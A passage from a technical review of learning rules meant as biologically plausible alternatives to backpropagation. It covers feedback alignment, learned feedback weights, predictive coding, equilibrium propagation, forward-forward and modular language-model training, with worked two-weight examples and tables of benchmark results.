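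A short calculation shows how. Take a linear network with an input x, a hidden layer and an output layer, and let the forward weights W₁ and W₂ start close to zero. If δ is the output error, feedback alignment first changes W₁ by −ηBδxᵀ. The same input now produces the hidden activity

h = −η |x|² B δ

where |x|² is the sum of the squared inputs. The output weights learn in the ordinary way, by −ηδhᵀ, which comes to

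ΔW₂ = η² |x|² δ δᵀ Bᵀ

The two minus signs cancel, so W₂ moves toward Bᵀ. The error signal carries information about B into the lower weights. These weights shape the hidden activity, which carries the information to the upper weights, so no synapse needs direct access to the strength of another.

Lillicrap and colleagues demonstrated the process by splitting training into three stages. They trained the lower weights with the upper ones frozen, then the upper weights with the lower ones frozen, then the lower weights again. In the last stage, the hidden layer learned effectively from random feedback because the upper weights had aligned with the feedback weights.

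### Feedback with the wrong sign

Suppose the feedback weight in the two-weight network is fixed at −1 instead of the correct value, 2. The output error is −1, so the hidden neuron receives −1 × −1 = 1, whereas backpropagation would send −2. So w₁ falls when it should rise. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes w₁ to 0.4 and w₂ to 2.05. The output drops from 1 to 0.82, further from the target of 2.

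If the steps are very small, the weights follow a simple curve. Write g for the gap between the target and the output. At each moment w₁ changes at the rate −g and w₂ at the rate g × w₁, so w₂ changes by −w₁ for each unit change in w₁. Starting from 0.5 and 2, this gives

w₂ = 2.125 − w₁²/2

and the output, w₁ × w₂, goes through these stages:

| w₁ | w₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
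| 0.00 | 2.13 | 0.00 |
| −1.19 | 1.42 | −1.69 |
| −2.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −2.43 | −0.82 | 2.00 |

The network gets worse for much of the run. But the wrong feedback has pushed w₁ below zero, which makes the hidden activity negative, and this pushes w₂ down. Once w₂ falls below zero, it has the same sign as the feedback weight, and the error signal then moves w₁ in the correct direction. The network reaches the target with both weights negative, a different solution from the one backpropagation would find. At the end, w₂ is −0.82 and the feedback weight is still −1, so they match in sign but not in size.

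A larger network rarely has such a bad start, since about half of its random feedback weights have the right sign by chance. In the 2016 experiments, a small linear network learned as fast with feedback alignment as with backpropagation, while node perturbation was slow. On MNIST, the error rate on test digits was 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. The error with feedback alignment was still only 2.4% after Lillicrap and colleagues randomly deleted half of the forward and half of the feedback connections, which left two neurons in adjacent layers with only a 25% chance of connecting in both directions.

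Agreement between the weights is not guaranteed, though. *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights* (2021) proves that two-layer networks can learn with random feedback, but finds that the weights align with the feedback only under regularization, such as a constant pull toward smaller weights. The two-weight example suggests a reason. Its constant 2.125 comes from the starting weights and never fades without such a pull.

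### Direct feedback and copied signs

Feedback alignment passes the error down one layer at a time. In *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Nøkland (2016) instead sent the output error straight to every hidden layer, each through its own fixed random weights. A hidden neuron's signal then depends only on the output error and its own feedback synapses, so no layer has to wait for an error from the layer above. The best network trained this way misclassified 1.45% of MNIST digits.

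In sign symmetry, each feedback synapse has the same sign as its forward partner but not the same strength. This would have prevented the bad start in the two-weight example. But part of the weight transport problem remains, because a forward weight in these networks can change sign during training, and its feedback partner must then change sign too. Li and Benna (2024), in *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, point out that nobody has shown how a biologically plausible synapse would learn its partner's sign. If the synapses obeyed Dale's law and never changed sign, genes or early development might set the signs once, but that would constrain the wiring much more than random feedback does.

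### Feedback connections that learn

The feedback weights can adapt to the forward weights, instead of staying fixed while the forward weights adapt to them. The proposals differ mainly in what information is used to estimate the strength of a forward connection, since that strength is not directly available at the feedback synapse.

A weight mirror uses noise to estimate the forward weights. Neurons in the lower layer fire at random, their activity passes through the forward weights, and each feedback synapse multiplies the lower neuron's noise by the upper neuron's response. If the hidden neuron in the two-weight network fluctuates by 0.1, the output fluctuates by 0.2 and the product is 0.02. A downward fluctuation of the same size gives the same product, because both numbers change sign. Dividing by the variance of the noise, 0.01, gives 2, the strength of w₂. Other neurons add noise to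 the estimate, but the average over many fluctuations is proportional to the forward weight. In its original form, the method needs a separate period of noise for each layer, during which ordinary learning stops.

The Kolen-Pollack rule, which dates from 1994, makes feedback weights match forward weights without measuring the forward weights. At each step, the forward and feedback synapses change by the same amount, which is the product of the lower neuron's activity and the upper neuron's error, both present at each synapse. Both weights also shrink by a small fraction. The shared change alone could only preserve an existing match, because it doesn't affect the difference between the weights, but the shrinking gradually reduces that difference. If the forward weight starts at 2, the feedback weight starts at −1 and both lose 1% per step, the gap falls from 3 to about 1.1 after 100 steps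 and to about 0.02 after 500.

Li and Benna object that both methods end with nearly identical forward and feedback weights, which anatomists do not find in the cortex. Their own method, product feedback alignment, sends the error through an extra population of neurons. Fixed random connections carry it there from the upper layer, and learned connections carry it on to the lower layer. A learned synapse changes by the product of the extra neuron's activity and the lower neuron's ordinary activity. If the random connections roughly preserve the error, the two sets of connections together come to act like Wᵀ, although no single synapse in them matches a forward one. No pair of neurons needs to connect in both directions. However, the method requires many neurons. In the MNIST experiments, the extra population was ten times the size of the layer that fed it.

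Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem*, criticise the Kolen-Pollack rule for a different reason. Two real synapses never change by exactly the same amount in response to the same events, so the rule replaces the problem of copying weights with the problem of copying weight changes. They propose a rule that relies on spike timing.

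Suppose neuron A strongly excites neuron B, and B weakly excites A. When A fires, B tends to fire soon afterwards, but A responds to B more slowly and less often. Both synapses are exposed to the same two spike trains, so the timing at either one contains information about the other. Under the rule, which is the reverse of classic spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires first and strengthens when its receiving neuron fires first. The changes are largest when the spikes are close together. If only the synapse from B to A follows the rule, it strengthens until its effect equals that of the synapse from A to B.

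The neurons have to be noisy, because otherwise weak synapses don't affect spike timing. The rule can operate while the network learns the task, so it needs no separate period of noise. It matches synapses by their effect on firing rather than their physical strength, and the two can differ if one synapse sits further out on a dendrite. Unlike product feedback alignment, it works only where neurons connect in both directions.

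### Results on ImageNet

These methods perform similarly on MNIST but differ more on harder image datasets. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues showed in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) that feedback alignment did well on MNIST but fell well behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many researchers took the result as evidence against the whole approach. A year later, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues reported in *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* that weight mirrors and a modified Kolen-Pollack rule beat both feedback alignment and sign symmetry on ImageNet, and nearly matched backpropagation. The earlier failure was therefore due to fixed random feedback and does not extend to every method that avoids weight transport.

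In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) looked for the cause of that failure by training convolutional networks of increasing depth on CIFAR-10. In a four-layer network, feedback alignment's signal began to align with backpropagation's, then stopped. Over 100 successive updates, backpropagation's gradients pointed in close to 100 independent directions, while feedback alignment's covered fewer than 20, and eventually about 12. This confined the weights to a small part of the space of possible settings, which may have been too little for the alignment to continue.

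Boeshertz and colleagues tried two remedies, and both helped a great deal. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's activity using its average and spread across a batch of images, and an optimiser called Muon boosts the weaker directions within each update. Adding random noise to the updates did not help, so the weak directions must have contained useful information. The researchers do not present either remedy as biological. Muon needs information about a whole table of weights at once, and batch normalisation needs statistics from many images, although real neurons have local ways of regulating their activity.

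Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, blame a different limitation, which is that fixed feedback weights are the same for every image. In backpropagation, a hidden neuron's effect on the output depends on which other neurons are active. The team attached a small side network to each hidden layer, trained it to predict the correct label, and used that network's slopes as the feedback.

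| Feedback method | Network | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | AlexNet | 0.1% | 53.0% | Boeshertz and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment, both remedies | AlexNet | 20.2% | 56.6% | Boeshertz and colleagues |
| Feedback alignment, both remedies | ResNet-18 | 27.4% | 68.2% | Boeshertz and colleagues |
| Direct feedback alignment, both remedies | ResNet-18 | 17.6% | 68.2% | Boeshertz and colleagues |
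| Sign symmetry | ResNet-18 | 64.6% | 69.7% | Li and Benna |
| Product feedback alignment | ResNet-18 | 68.5% | 69.7% | Li and Benna |
| Product feedback alignment, orthogonal version | ResNet-18 | 69.3% | 69.7% | Li and Benna |
| Direct feedback alignment, three modules | ResNet-32 | 44.2% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
| Nonlinear direct feedback, three modules | ResNet-32 | 61.3% | 69.2% | Lin and colleagues |
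| Nonlinear direct feedback, three modules | ViT-Tiny | 66.3% | 73.6% | Lin and colleagues |

AlexNet and the ResNets are convolutional networks, and ViT-Tiny is a small transformer. Guessing gives 0.1% accuracy, so plain feedback alignment learned nothing in AlexNet. The orthogonal version of product feedback alignment starts with specially arranged random connections that preserve the error better, but it is unclear how a brain would arrange them.

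The results from Lin and colleagues still depend partly on backpropagation, because they divided each network into three modules and let ordinary gradients flow inside each one. When they split ResNet-32 into 16 modules, the finest division they tested, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.5%, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation. Calculating the slopes of a side network also requires using that network's own weights backward, so the method still needs weight transport on a smaller scale.

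Learned feedback is clearly the stronger option, and networks can use noise to learn it more efficiently than the earlier formula implies. A layer's activity usually varies along far fewer directions than it has neurons, and Kang and colleagues found that gradients lie mostly along those same directions, so they confined the noise to them. If a layer of 10,000 neurons varies along 100 directions that contain 80% of the gradient's squared length, 100 perturbations give an estimate about 51 degrees from the true gradient, compared with about 84 degrees for unrestricted noise. In AlexNet on ImageNet, a weight mirror did significantly better with confined noise than with ordinary noise, but backpropagation did better than either.

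### Checking that hidden layers have learned

Papers on feedback alignment usually report the network's accuracy and the cosine between its error signals and backpropagation's. Hao, Wan and Zhai (2026), in *What Accuracy and Gradient Cosine Miss*, show that both can look reasonable even when the hidden layers have learned nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, one of their networks reached 34.5% accuracy with feedback alignment, with an average cosine of 0.48. An identical network whose hidden blocks stayed at their random starting values reached 34.9%. Direct feedback alignment reached 29.7%, and backpropagation reached 60.7%.

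An average cosine can mislead because it hides differences between layers. In another network, the cosine for feedback alignment was 0.95 in the deepest block and about 0.01 in the shallowest. In some designs, the backpropagation gradient also becomes so small that it is little more than rounding error, so comparing the error signal with it is not valid. Even valid cosines predicted accuracy poorly. Of four methods that Hao and colleagues compared, the one with the highest cosine, 0.68, reached 36.0% accuracy, while one with a cosine of 0.32 reached 45.3%.

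They recommend checking that activity has not grown out of control from block to block, that the backpropagation gradient is large enough to compare with, and that the trained network beats one with frozen random blocks by at least two percentage points. The frozen comparison seems the most valuable, since it directly tests whether the hidden layers contribute anything. The original 2016 study included a similar control, and its four-layer network did better when the lowest weights could learn than when they were frozen, so the new criticism does not overturn that result. The failures came from small and medium-sized networks with shortcut connections between blocks, and other designs may behave differently.

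### Delays between activity and error

Computer simulations usually deliver an error together with the activity that caused it. *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?* (Bacvanski, Liu and Poggio, 2025) describes a model in which activity, errors and weights change continuously, with no separate phases for use and learning. In this model, a synapse learns in proportion to how long its input overlaps with the matching error. If an image lasts time T and its error arrives with a delay Δ, the useful part of the weight change is proportional to T − |Δ|, or zero when the delay is longer than T.

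If an image lasts 200 milliseconds and its error arrives 50 milliseconds late, the two overlap for 150 milliseconds. During the other 50, the synapse combines the activity with an error from a different image. On a reduced version of MNIST, networks still learned with moderate delays, but their accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of guessing, once the delay was as long as the image.

When errors travel layer by layer, learning is harder in deeper networks because each extra layer adds to the delay. Deeper networks therefore needed each input to be presented for longer, and they tolerated less delay. Direct feedback largely avoids this delay, an advantage that its ImageNet scores do not reflect. Eligibility traces could also bridge the delay, but the model does not include them.

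### The objections that remain

This work has largely answered the objection about weight transport. Networks can now learn difficult image recognition in several ways that don't require any synapse to have access to another's strength. Each way requires something that anatomists and physiologists can look for in the brain, such as periods of noise, a large extra population of neurons, or connections in both directions. The evidence for fixed random feedback is much weaker. It works in shallow networks but performs far worse in deep ones, even with the remedies that help.

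The other objections mostly stand. All the feedback methods still need a target, and the error still has to reach hidden neurons without disturbing their activity. In Lillicrap and colleagues' model, feedback changes only how synapses learn, but they thought that feedback in real circuits probably changes the neurons' activity too. To represent negative errors, they relied on a baseline firing rate, like that of the climbing fibres in the cerebellum. Backpropagation through time also still requires a long memory when B replaces Wᵀ.

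Learning from a shared reward, by contrast, needs no target for each output, no negative errors and no backward pass. A weight can keep the same random shift throughout a long movement and be updated from a single result at the end. But this method is slow in large networks. The weight mirror suggests how a brain might combine the two methods, because it uses noise to learn the feedback connections rather than the task itself. It does this by comparing neurons' noise with the response one layer up, so it needs no reward and can work even when the animal is not practising anything.

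## Learning rules that do without a backward pass

Feedback alignment changes the connections that carry errors backward, but it still needs a separate backward pass after the forward one. Several other learning rules do without one. Some let the whole network settle into a new pattern of activity once the target arrives, and use the shift in activity as the error signal. Others train each part of the network on its own objective, and still others replace the backward pass through time with a running record at each synapse.

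### Predictive coding

Predictive coding began in 1982 as a theory of the retina and later became a general theory of the cortex. Its main idea is that neurons pass on only the part of a signal that other neurons failed to predict. *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2017) turned predictive coding into a way of training a network on inputs and targets.

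Each layer contains value neurons, which hold the layer's activity, and error neurons, which hold the difference between that activity and the previous layer's prediction of it. The network's energy is half the sum of the squared errors. During training, the input and output layers stay fixed at the input and the target. The hidden activity changes until the energy stops falling, and the weights change only after that, in the direction that reduces it further.

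In the two-weight network from the earlier sections, the input is 1, w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is 2 and the target is 2. The energy is

E = ½(h − w₁)² + ½(2 − w₂h)²

where h is the hidden neuron's activity. The forward pass gives h = 0.5, so at first the hidden error is 0, the output error is 1 and the energy is 0.5. The hidden neuron then follows the slope of the energy downhill, moving at the rate

−(h − w₁) + w₂(2 − w₂h)

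With a step size of 0.1, the hidden neuron's activity goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and so on, settling at 0.9. The errors are then 0.4 at the hidden neuron and 0.2 at the output, and the energy is 0.1.

These errors have the same 2 to 1 ratio as backpropagation's error signals, −2 and −1. The signs differ because predictive coding subtracts the prediction from the target. The ratios match because the hidden neuron's activity stops changing when the two terms above cancel, which happens when its error equals w₂ times the output error. Backpropagation also computes the hidden error by multiplying the output error by w₂.

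Each weight changes by η times the sending neuron's activity times the receiving neuron's error. That gives 1 × 0.4η = 0.4η for w₁ and 0.9 × 0.2η = 0.18η for w₂, whereas backpropagation gives 2η and 0.5η. A larger learning rate could make up for the smaller size of the changes, but not for the difference in their ratio. Here w₁ changes 2.2 times as much as w₂, compared with four times as much under backpropagation. The ratios differ because the hidden activity moved from 0.5 to 0.9 during settling.

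The weight changes are local, but the output error reaches the hidden neuron through a feedback connection of strength w₂, so the weight transport problem remains. In Whittington and Bogacz's model, as in Abel and Ullman's, the forward and feedback synapses change by equal amounts, so they have to match from the start.

Their network, with two hidden layers of 600 neurons and 20 settling steps per image, matched backpropagation's error of 1.7% to 1.8% on MNIST. They also showed that a small predictive coding network that had learned to associate two quantities could estimate either one from the other, which an ordinary feedforward network can't do.

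### When predictive coding matches backpropagation

The errors in a settled predictive coding network always follow backpropagation's recursion. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (2022) explains that they equal backpropagation's errors whenever the activities equal their forward-pass values. If the network already predicts the target perfectly, the activities stay the same and neither method changes the weights. If the prediction is close, the activities move only slightly and the two methods' weight changes are similar. Three known methods make the weight changes match when the prediction is poor.

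Whittington and Bogacz divide each error by a variance, so a large output variance reduces the target's influence. With an output variance of 100, the hidden neuron in the example settles at about 0.52 instead of 0.9. If the learning rate is raised 100-fold to compensate, the weight changes are 1.92η and 0.50η, close to backpropagation's 2η and 0.5η. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) notes that an exact match would require an infinite ratio between the variances. Whittington and Bogacz concede that learning from such small errors is less plausible in a brain, though their network did well on MNIST without relying on them.

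When the target first appears, the activity of the hidden neuron in the example starts to change at a rate of exactly 2, the size of backpropagation's error signal. *Predictive Coding* (2022) describes a variant called Z-IL that updates each layer's weights at the first step in which an error reaches that layer. Its weight changes are identical to backpropagation's, but each layer has to learn at a different, precisely timed moment, which requires outside control.

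**Fixed predictions.** The network can also hold every prediction at its forward-pass value while the activities settle. In the example, the output error then stays at 1, and the hidden neuron settles at 2.5 with an error of 2. The weight changes are exactly 2η and 0.5η if they also use the original activity of 0.5.

Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, proved that the fixed-prediction version gives exact gradients in any feedforward network if it starts from the forward pass, uses a settling step of 1 and runs for at least as many steps as there are layers. The proof also shows that under these conditions each layer's error changes only once, when it receives the error from the layer above. The procedure is therefore backpropagation with extra steps, and Rosenbaum questions whether it is any more biologically plausible. The network also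 has to store its forward-pass activity while its neurons take on other values, which was one of the original objections to backpropagation.

Without fixed predictions, predictive coding is a different learning rule from backpropagation and has to be judged on its own results. In Rosenbaum's tests, it trained a five-layer network on MNIST about as well as backpropagation, although many of its weight changes pointed in clearly different directions from backpropagation's. It failed to train a six-layer network on CIFAR-10 at all. The version with fixed predictions succeeded on CIFAR-10 but took 848 seconds, or 300 with a settling step of 1, compared with 58 for backpropagation. These times are little guide to speed in brains, where all neurons could settle at once.

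### Why deep networks are harder to settle

When the target appears, only the output layer has an error. Casnici, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) prove in *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen–Pollack Feedback Alignment* that the error moves back by at most one layer per settling step and shrinks on the way. With a step size of 0.1, the hidden neuron in the two-weight network first receives an error of 0.2 instead of 2. If every layer shrinks the error tenfold, a layer five places below the output first receives an error 100,000 times too small.

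Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, found the same problem in trained networks. Errors in the early layers were several orders of magnitude smaller than in the late ones, and accuracy fell once networks had more than five to seven layers. Their main remedy amplifies the error when it first reaches each layer, which cancels the shrinkage. They also used forward-pass predictions when updating the weights, and admit that this makes the method less plausible. With both changes, 15-layer networks were competitive with backpropagation on Tiny ImageNet.

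Casnici and colleagues instead added learned feedback connections from the output directly to every hidden layer. These connections drive a small preliminary weight change, which creates an error in every layer at once. The method then needed only one settling step to equal or beat ordinary predictive coding, and training time fell by more than 60% in networks of seven and nine layers. The cortex might have such connections, but adding them makes the method partly a form of direct feedback alignment.

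### Contrastive Hebbian learning

A related family of methods compares two settled states of the same network. It goes back to Hopfield networks, in which every connection runs in both directions with equal strength and activity settles into a state of low energy. Hebb's rule alone does not work well in these networks. It strengthens connections between neurons that are already active together, which makes those neurons more active, and many weights eventually grow without limit (Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues, 2022, *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*).

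Contrastive Hebbian learning adds a subtraction. In the free phase, the input is fixed and the rest of the network settles. In the clamped phase, the output is held at the target and the network settles again. Each weight then changes by

Δw = η × (xy in the clamped phase − xy in the free phase)

where x and y are the activities of the two neurons it joins. When both phases give the same activity, learning stops.

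The usual two-weight network can't illustrate this, because a two-way connection of strength 2 between linear neurons would make their activity grow without limit. This example instead uses an input of 1, a w₁ of 0.75, a two-way connection w₂ of 0.5 and a target of 1. In the free phase, the hidden neuron settles at 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 and the output at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Clamping the output at 1 raises the hidden neuron to 1.25. So w₁ rises by (1.25 − 1)η = 0.25η and w₂ by (1.25 × 1 − 1 × 0.5)η = 0.75η. Gradient descent on half the squared output error would also raise both weights, but in slightly different proportions, by 0.33η and 0.83η.

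In a larger network, clamping the output can move the activity to an unrelated low-energy state, which makes the comparison between the two phases misleading. Xie and Seung showed in 2003 that the method approximates backpropagation if the feedback connections are very weak. To compensate for the weak feedback, learning rates must increase exponentially with a layer's distance from the output.

### Equilibrium propagation

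Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, solved these problems by nudging the output slightly toward the target instead of clamping it. If E is the network's own energy and C is the cost (half the squared difference between output and target), the network settles to minimise

F = E + βC

In the free phase β is zero, and in the nudged phase it is a small number. The weight change is the same difference of products as before, divided by β:

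Δw = (η/β) × (xy in the nudged phase − xy in the free phase)

Scellier and Bengio proved that as β approaches zero, this becomes exact gradient descent on the cost of the free phase's output. The theorem holds for any pattern of connections as long as they are symmetric, so the network doesn't need layers.

Let G be the total energy after settling, which depends on both β and the weights. Because the activity is at a minimum of F, a tiny shift in it has no first-order effect on the energy. G therefore changes with β at the rate C, and with a weight w at the rate −xy, since w enters the Hopfield energy only through the term −wxy. The order of the two derivatives does not matter, so the rate at which C changes with w equals the rate at which −xy changes with β. The first of these rates is the gradient, and two settled states are enough to estimate the second.

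In the example above, the estimates approach the true gradient as β shrinks:

| Method | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Hebbian learning | 0.250η | 0.750η |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.1 | 0.294η | 0.753η |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.01 | 0.329η | 0.825η |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.339η | 0.842η |
| Exact gradient | 0.333η | 0.833η |

The method in the fourth row compares the state nudged toward the target with the state nudged equally strongly away from it, rather than with the free state. According to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021), the error in the estimate is proportional to β for a single nudge and to β² for the symmetric pair.

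One advantage of equilibrium propagation as a model of the brain is that neurons do the same thing in both phases. No separate circuit computes errors, and the phases differ locally only in whether synapses may change. The rule also fits the idea that synapses respond to changes in the receiving neuron's firing. If each direction of a connection changes in proportion to the sender's activity times the change in the receiver's activity, the total for both directions over the nudged phase is the rule's difference of products, up to the factor 1/β.

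The model still needs symmetric weights, which Scellier and Bengio call perhaps the most important unresolved point. It also needs something to mark the two phases. Their networks, with one to three hidden layers, reached 0% training error and 2% to 3% test error on MNIST.

Millidge and colleagues showed that predictive coding with a weak target, contrastive Hebbian learning with weak feedback and equilibrium propagation all approximate backpropagation for the same reason. Without a target, the network settles into a free state in which its internal forces balance, so adding a target introduces the only unbalanced force. The resulting change in activity approximates the gradient as long as the network stays close to the free state. All three methods match backpropagation best when this change is smallest, which is a difficulty for them as brain models because noise in real neurons could obscure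 it.

### Predictive coding on ImageNet

For years these methods worked only on small problems. The largest tests of predictive coding used Tiny ImageNet, and those of equilibrium propagation used ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier combined the two methods to train a ten-layer convolutional network on full-size ImageNet photographs (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*).

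The combination saves computation because the free state of a predictive coding network is the result of a forward pass, with every error at zero, so only the nudged state needs settling. The team nudged the output both toward and away from the correct label and compared the resulting states. They found that about one settling step per layer was enough.

The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of images (the top-5 error), compared with 12.20% for backpropagation. The single best guess was wrong for 33.81% of images, compared with 32.35%. Adding shortcut connections between layers left the gap almost unchanged. These results are far better than those fixed random feedback has achieved on ImageNet.

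In smaller experiments, clamping the output partway to the target worked about as well as nudging it on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. On the shrunken ImageNet, nudging worked significantly better when combined with cross-entropy, a loss designed for classification. Performance hardly changed as the nudging strength varied from 0.0002 to 0.1.

Kerjan and colleagues conclude that equilibrium propagation itself is probably not what has held back training in physical systems such as electrical circuits. Their aim is energy-efficient hardware, not a model of the brain, and they did not try to solve weight transport, so errors still travel back through exact copies of the forward weights as the network settles. Comparing two nudged states is also hard to justify in neurons. A simpler version, which nudges the network once per image, randomly toward or away from the target, had a top-5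 error of 14.02%. It needs no memory of another state, but each synapse would still need a signal giving the nudge's direction.

### A goal for each layer

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, sends no error signals between layers. The network receives positive examples, such as an image paired with its correct label, and negative ones, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer computes a "goodness" score, originally the sum of its squared activities, and adjusts its own weights to raise the score for positive examples and lower it for negative ones.

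The loss for a layer is

−log σ(G⁺ − θ) − log σ(θ − G⁻)

where G⁺ and G⁻ are the goodness of a positive and a negative example, θ is a threshold, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two neurons have activities of 1 and 2, the goodness is 5. With a threshold of 4, the layer assigns that example a 73% probability of being positive. A positive example would push the goodness higher still, and a negative one would push it down.

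This removes the need for feedback connections, stored activity and a separate error network, but it lowers accuracy. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) tested several versions on CIFAR-10 using standard deep networks. Methods that train layers on goodness reached 31% to 42% accuracy, while backpropagation reached 95% to 96%. Training each layer to predict the correct label directly scored about 5 to 8 percentage points below backpropagation.

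The September 2026 study gives two explanations. One is that the layers all learn at once, so every change in one layer alters the input to the next. In a simplified model, the loss fell quickly and then stalled. The other is that different inputs become more alike in deeper layers. The layers' learning signals then point in nearly the same direction, so additional layers contribute little. Backpropagation avoids this because it sends back different errors for two images that need different answers, even if a layer has begun to represent them similarly.

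The mathematical guarantees behind both explanations rest on strong assumptions, some of which are plausible mainly near the start of training, but two experiments support the explanations. In one, Wu and colleagues divided a 12-layer network into blocks and let gradients flow within blocks but not between them. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.0% with 12 single-layer blocks, 67.6% with four blocks, 76.2% with two and 78.7% with one. Ordinary backpropagation reached 85.7%. Most of the drop in accuracy with 12 blocks therefore came from dividing the network, and the remaining seven points came from using goodness instead of the usual loss function.

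In the other experiment, they spread each weight update more evenly across its possible directions, much as the optimiser Muon does. This raised forward-forward's accuracy in a small network from 47.4% to 57.7%, while backpropagation, already near 78%, gained little. Narrow updates, which are also part of the problem in feedback alignment, therefore explain only part of forward-forward's lower accuracy.

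The gap widened in language models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and lower is better. In a model with 7 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), perplexity was 516 with forward-forward and 138 with backpropagation, a ratio of 3.7. At 124 million parameters, the figures were 258 and 28, a ratio of 9.2. Layers trained to predict the next piece of text directly did much better, with a perplexity of 42 in the largest model, but they also fell further behind backpropagation as the models grew.

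### Language models trained in modules

Larger blocks can reverse that trend. In *SOLO* (September 2026), Yin, Wang and colleagues divided 24-layer language models into two or four modules and passed no gradient between modules. They trained models of 340 million to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The last stage of a language model is its readout, a large table of weights that turns the final activity into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In earlier versions of local learning, each module learned to predict the next token through a small extra network with its own readout. SOLO instead gives every module a read-only copy of the final readout. Only the last module's loss changes the original, and the extra networks are discarded after training.

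| Parameters | Measure | Backpropagation | SOLO, two modules | SOLO, four modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | Accuracy | 41.5% | 41.5% | 41.0% |
| 340 million | Perplexity | 28.04 | 29.05 | 31.19 |
| 1.3 billion | Accuracy | 45.9% | 45.4% | 45.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Perplexity | 21.61 | 22.29 | 23.59 |
| 2 billion | Accuracy | 46.1% | 45.8% | 45.3% |
| 2 billion | Perplexity | 20.93 | 21.57 | 22.21 |

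SOLO's average accuracy on six zero-shot tests, in which the model answers without examples or further training, stayed within one percentage point of backpropagation's at every model size. With four modules, its perplexity was 11.2% worse than backpropagation's in the smallest model and 6.1% worse in the largest.

Sharing the readout accounts for part of this. At 1.3 billion parameters with two modules, average accuracy was 45.4% with the shared readout and 43.8% with private ones. In smaller models, the average cosine similarity between a module's gradient and the backpropagation gradient was 0.70 with the shared readout, 0.52 with private readouts and 0.32 with random ones. Sharing brought no consistent benefit in image classification, which has far fewer possible answers.

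SOLO still uses ordinary backpropagation inside each module, through six or twelve layers at a time, so it is not a model of the brain. It also copies the readout's weights exactly, which is another form of weight transport. Yin and colleagues did not test eight modules at this scale because the extra networks would have added too much computation. The experiment does show that the lower half of a large network can learn useful features without any error signal from the final output, as long as it receives the correct answer directly. If the cortex worked this way, each region would need its own source of targets and a way to assign credit within the region.

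### Eligibility traces and e-prop

None of these methods was designed to learn from sequences. Backpropagation through time does so by storing every past activity and then running through the sequence in reverse. Eligibility traces avoid both steps. Each synapse keeps a running estimate of how much its strength has affected the receiving neuron's present state.

Take the earlier example of a neuron that feeds half of its activity back to itself and receives a single input of 1. Its activity goes 1, 0.5, 0.25, and its error at the third step is −0.75. If the input arrives through a synapse of strength 1, the trace at that synapse follows a similar rule:

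trace now = 0.5 × previous trace + current input

so it also goes 1, 0.5, 0.25. Multiplying the error by the trace gives −0.75 × 0.25 = −0.1875. Backpropagation through time reaches the same number by carrying the error back two steps, halving it each time, and multiplying it by the original input. The trace needs only one stored number per synapse, however long the sequence is.

In a network, a synapse can also affect its neuron's future activity through other neurons. Suppose the neuron excites a second neuron with strength 0.5, and the second excites the first with strength 0.4. This loop takes two steps and adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the first neuron's activity at step three. The synapse's true effect is now 0.45, but its trace is still 0.25. A trace that included every such route would need a number for each pairing of a synapse with a neuron, which comes to a billion numbers in a fully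 connected network of 1,000 neurons.

E-prop (eligibility propagation), which Guillaume Bellec, Wolfgang Maass and colleagues developed for networks of spiking neurons, uses the simpler trace. At each moment, every synapse changes by its trace times a learning signal that carries the current output error to the receiving neuron. This signal can arrive through random feedback connections, as in feedback alignment, so e-prop doesn't need weight transport. Some neurons also become harder to excite after they fire, and recover slowly. Because this change is part of the neuron's state, it lengthens the traces and helps connect an error with a much earlier event.

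The method ignores how present activity affects future errors through other neurons, so it can miss the long chains of effects that backpropagation through time captures. It still performed well in the original demonstrations, which included speech recognition and simple Atari games. These are much smaller problems than training a large language model.

### Objections removed and scale reached

No method removes every biological objection, and the largest-scale results come from methods that still use exact copies of the weights or some ordinary backpropagation. The table includes feedback alignment for comparison.

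| Method | Objection it removes | What it still requires | Largest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, fixed random weights | Weight transport | A separate error signal and a target | ResNet-18 on ImageNet: 27.4% accuracy, against 68.2% for backpropagation |
| Feedback alignment, learned weights | Weight transport | The same, plus a way to learn the feedback | ResNet-18 on ImageNet: 69.3%, against 69.7% |
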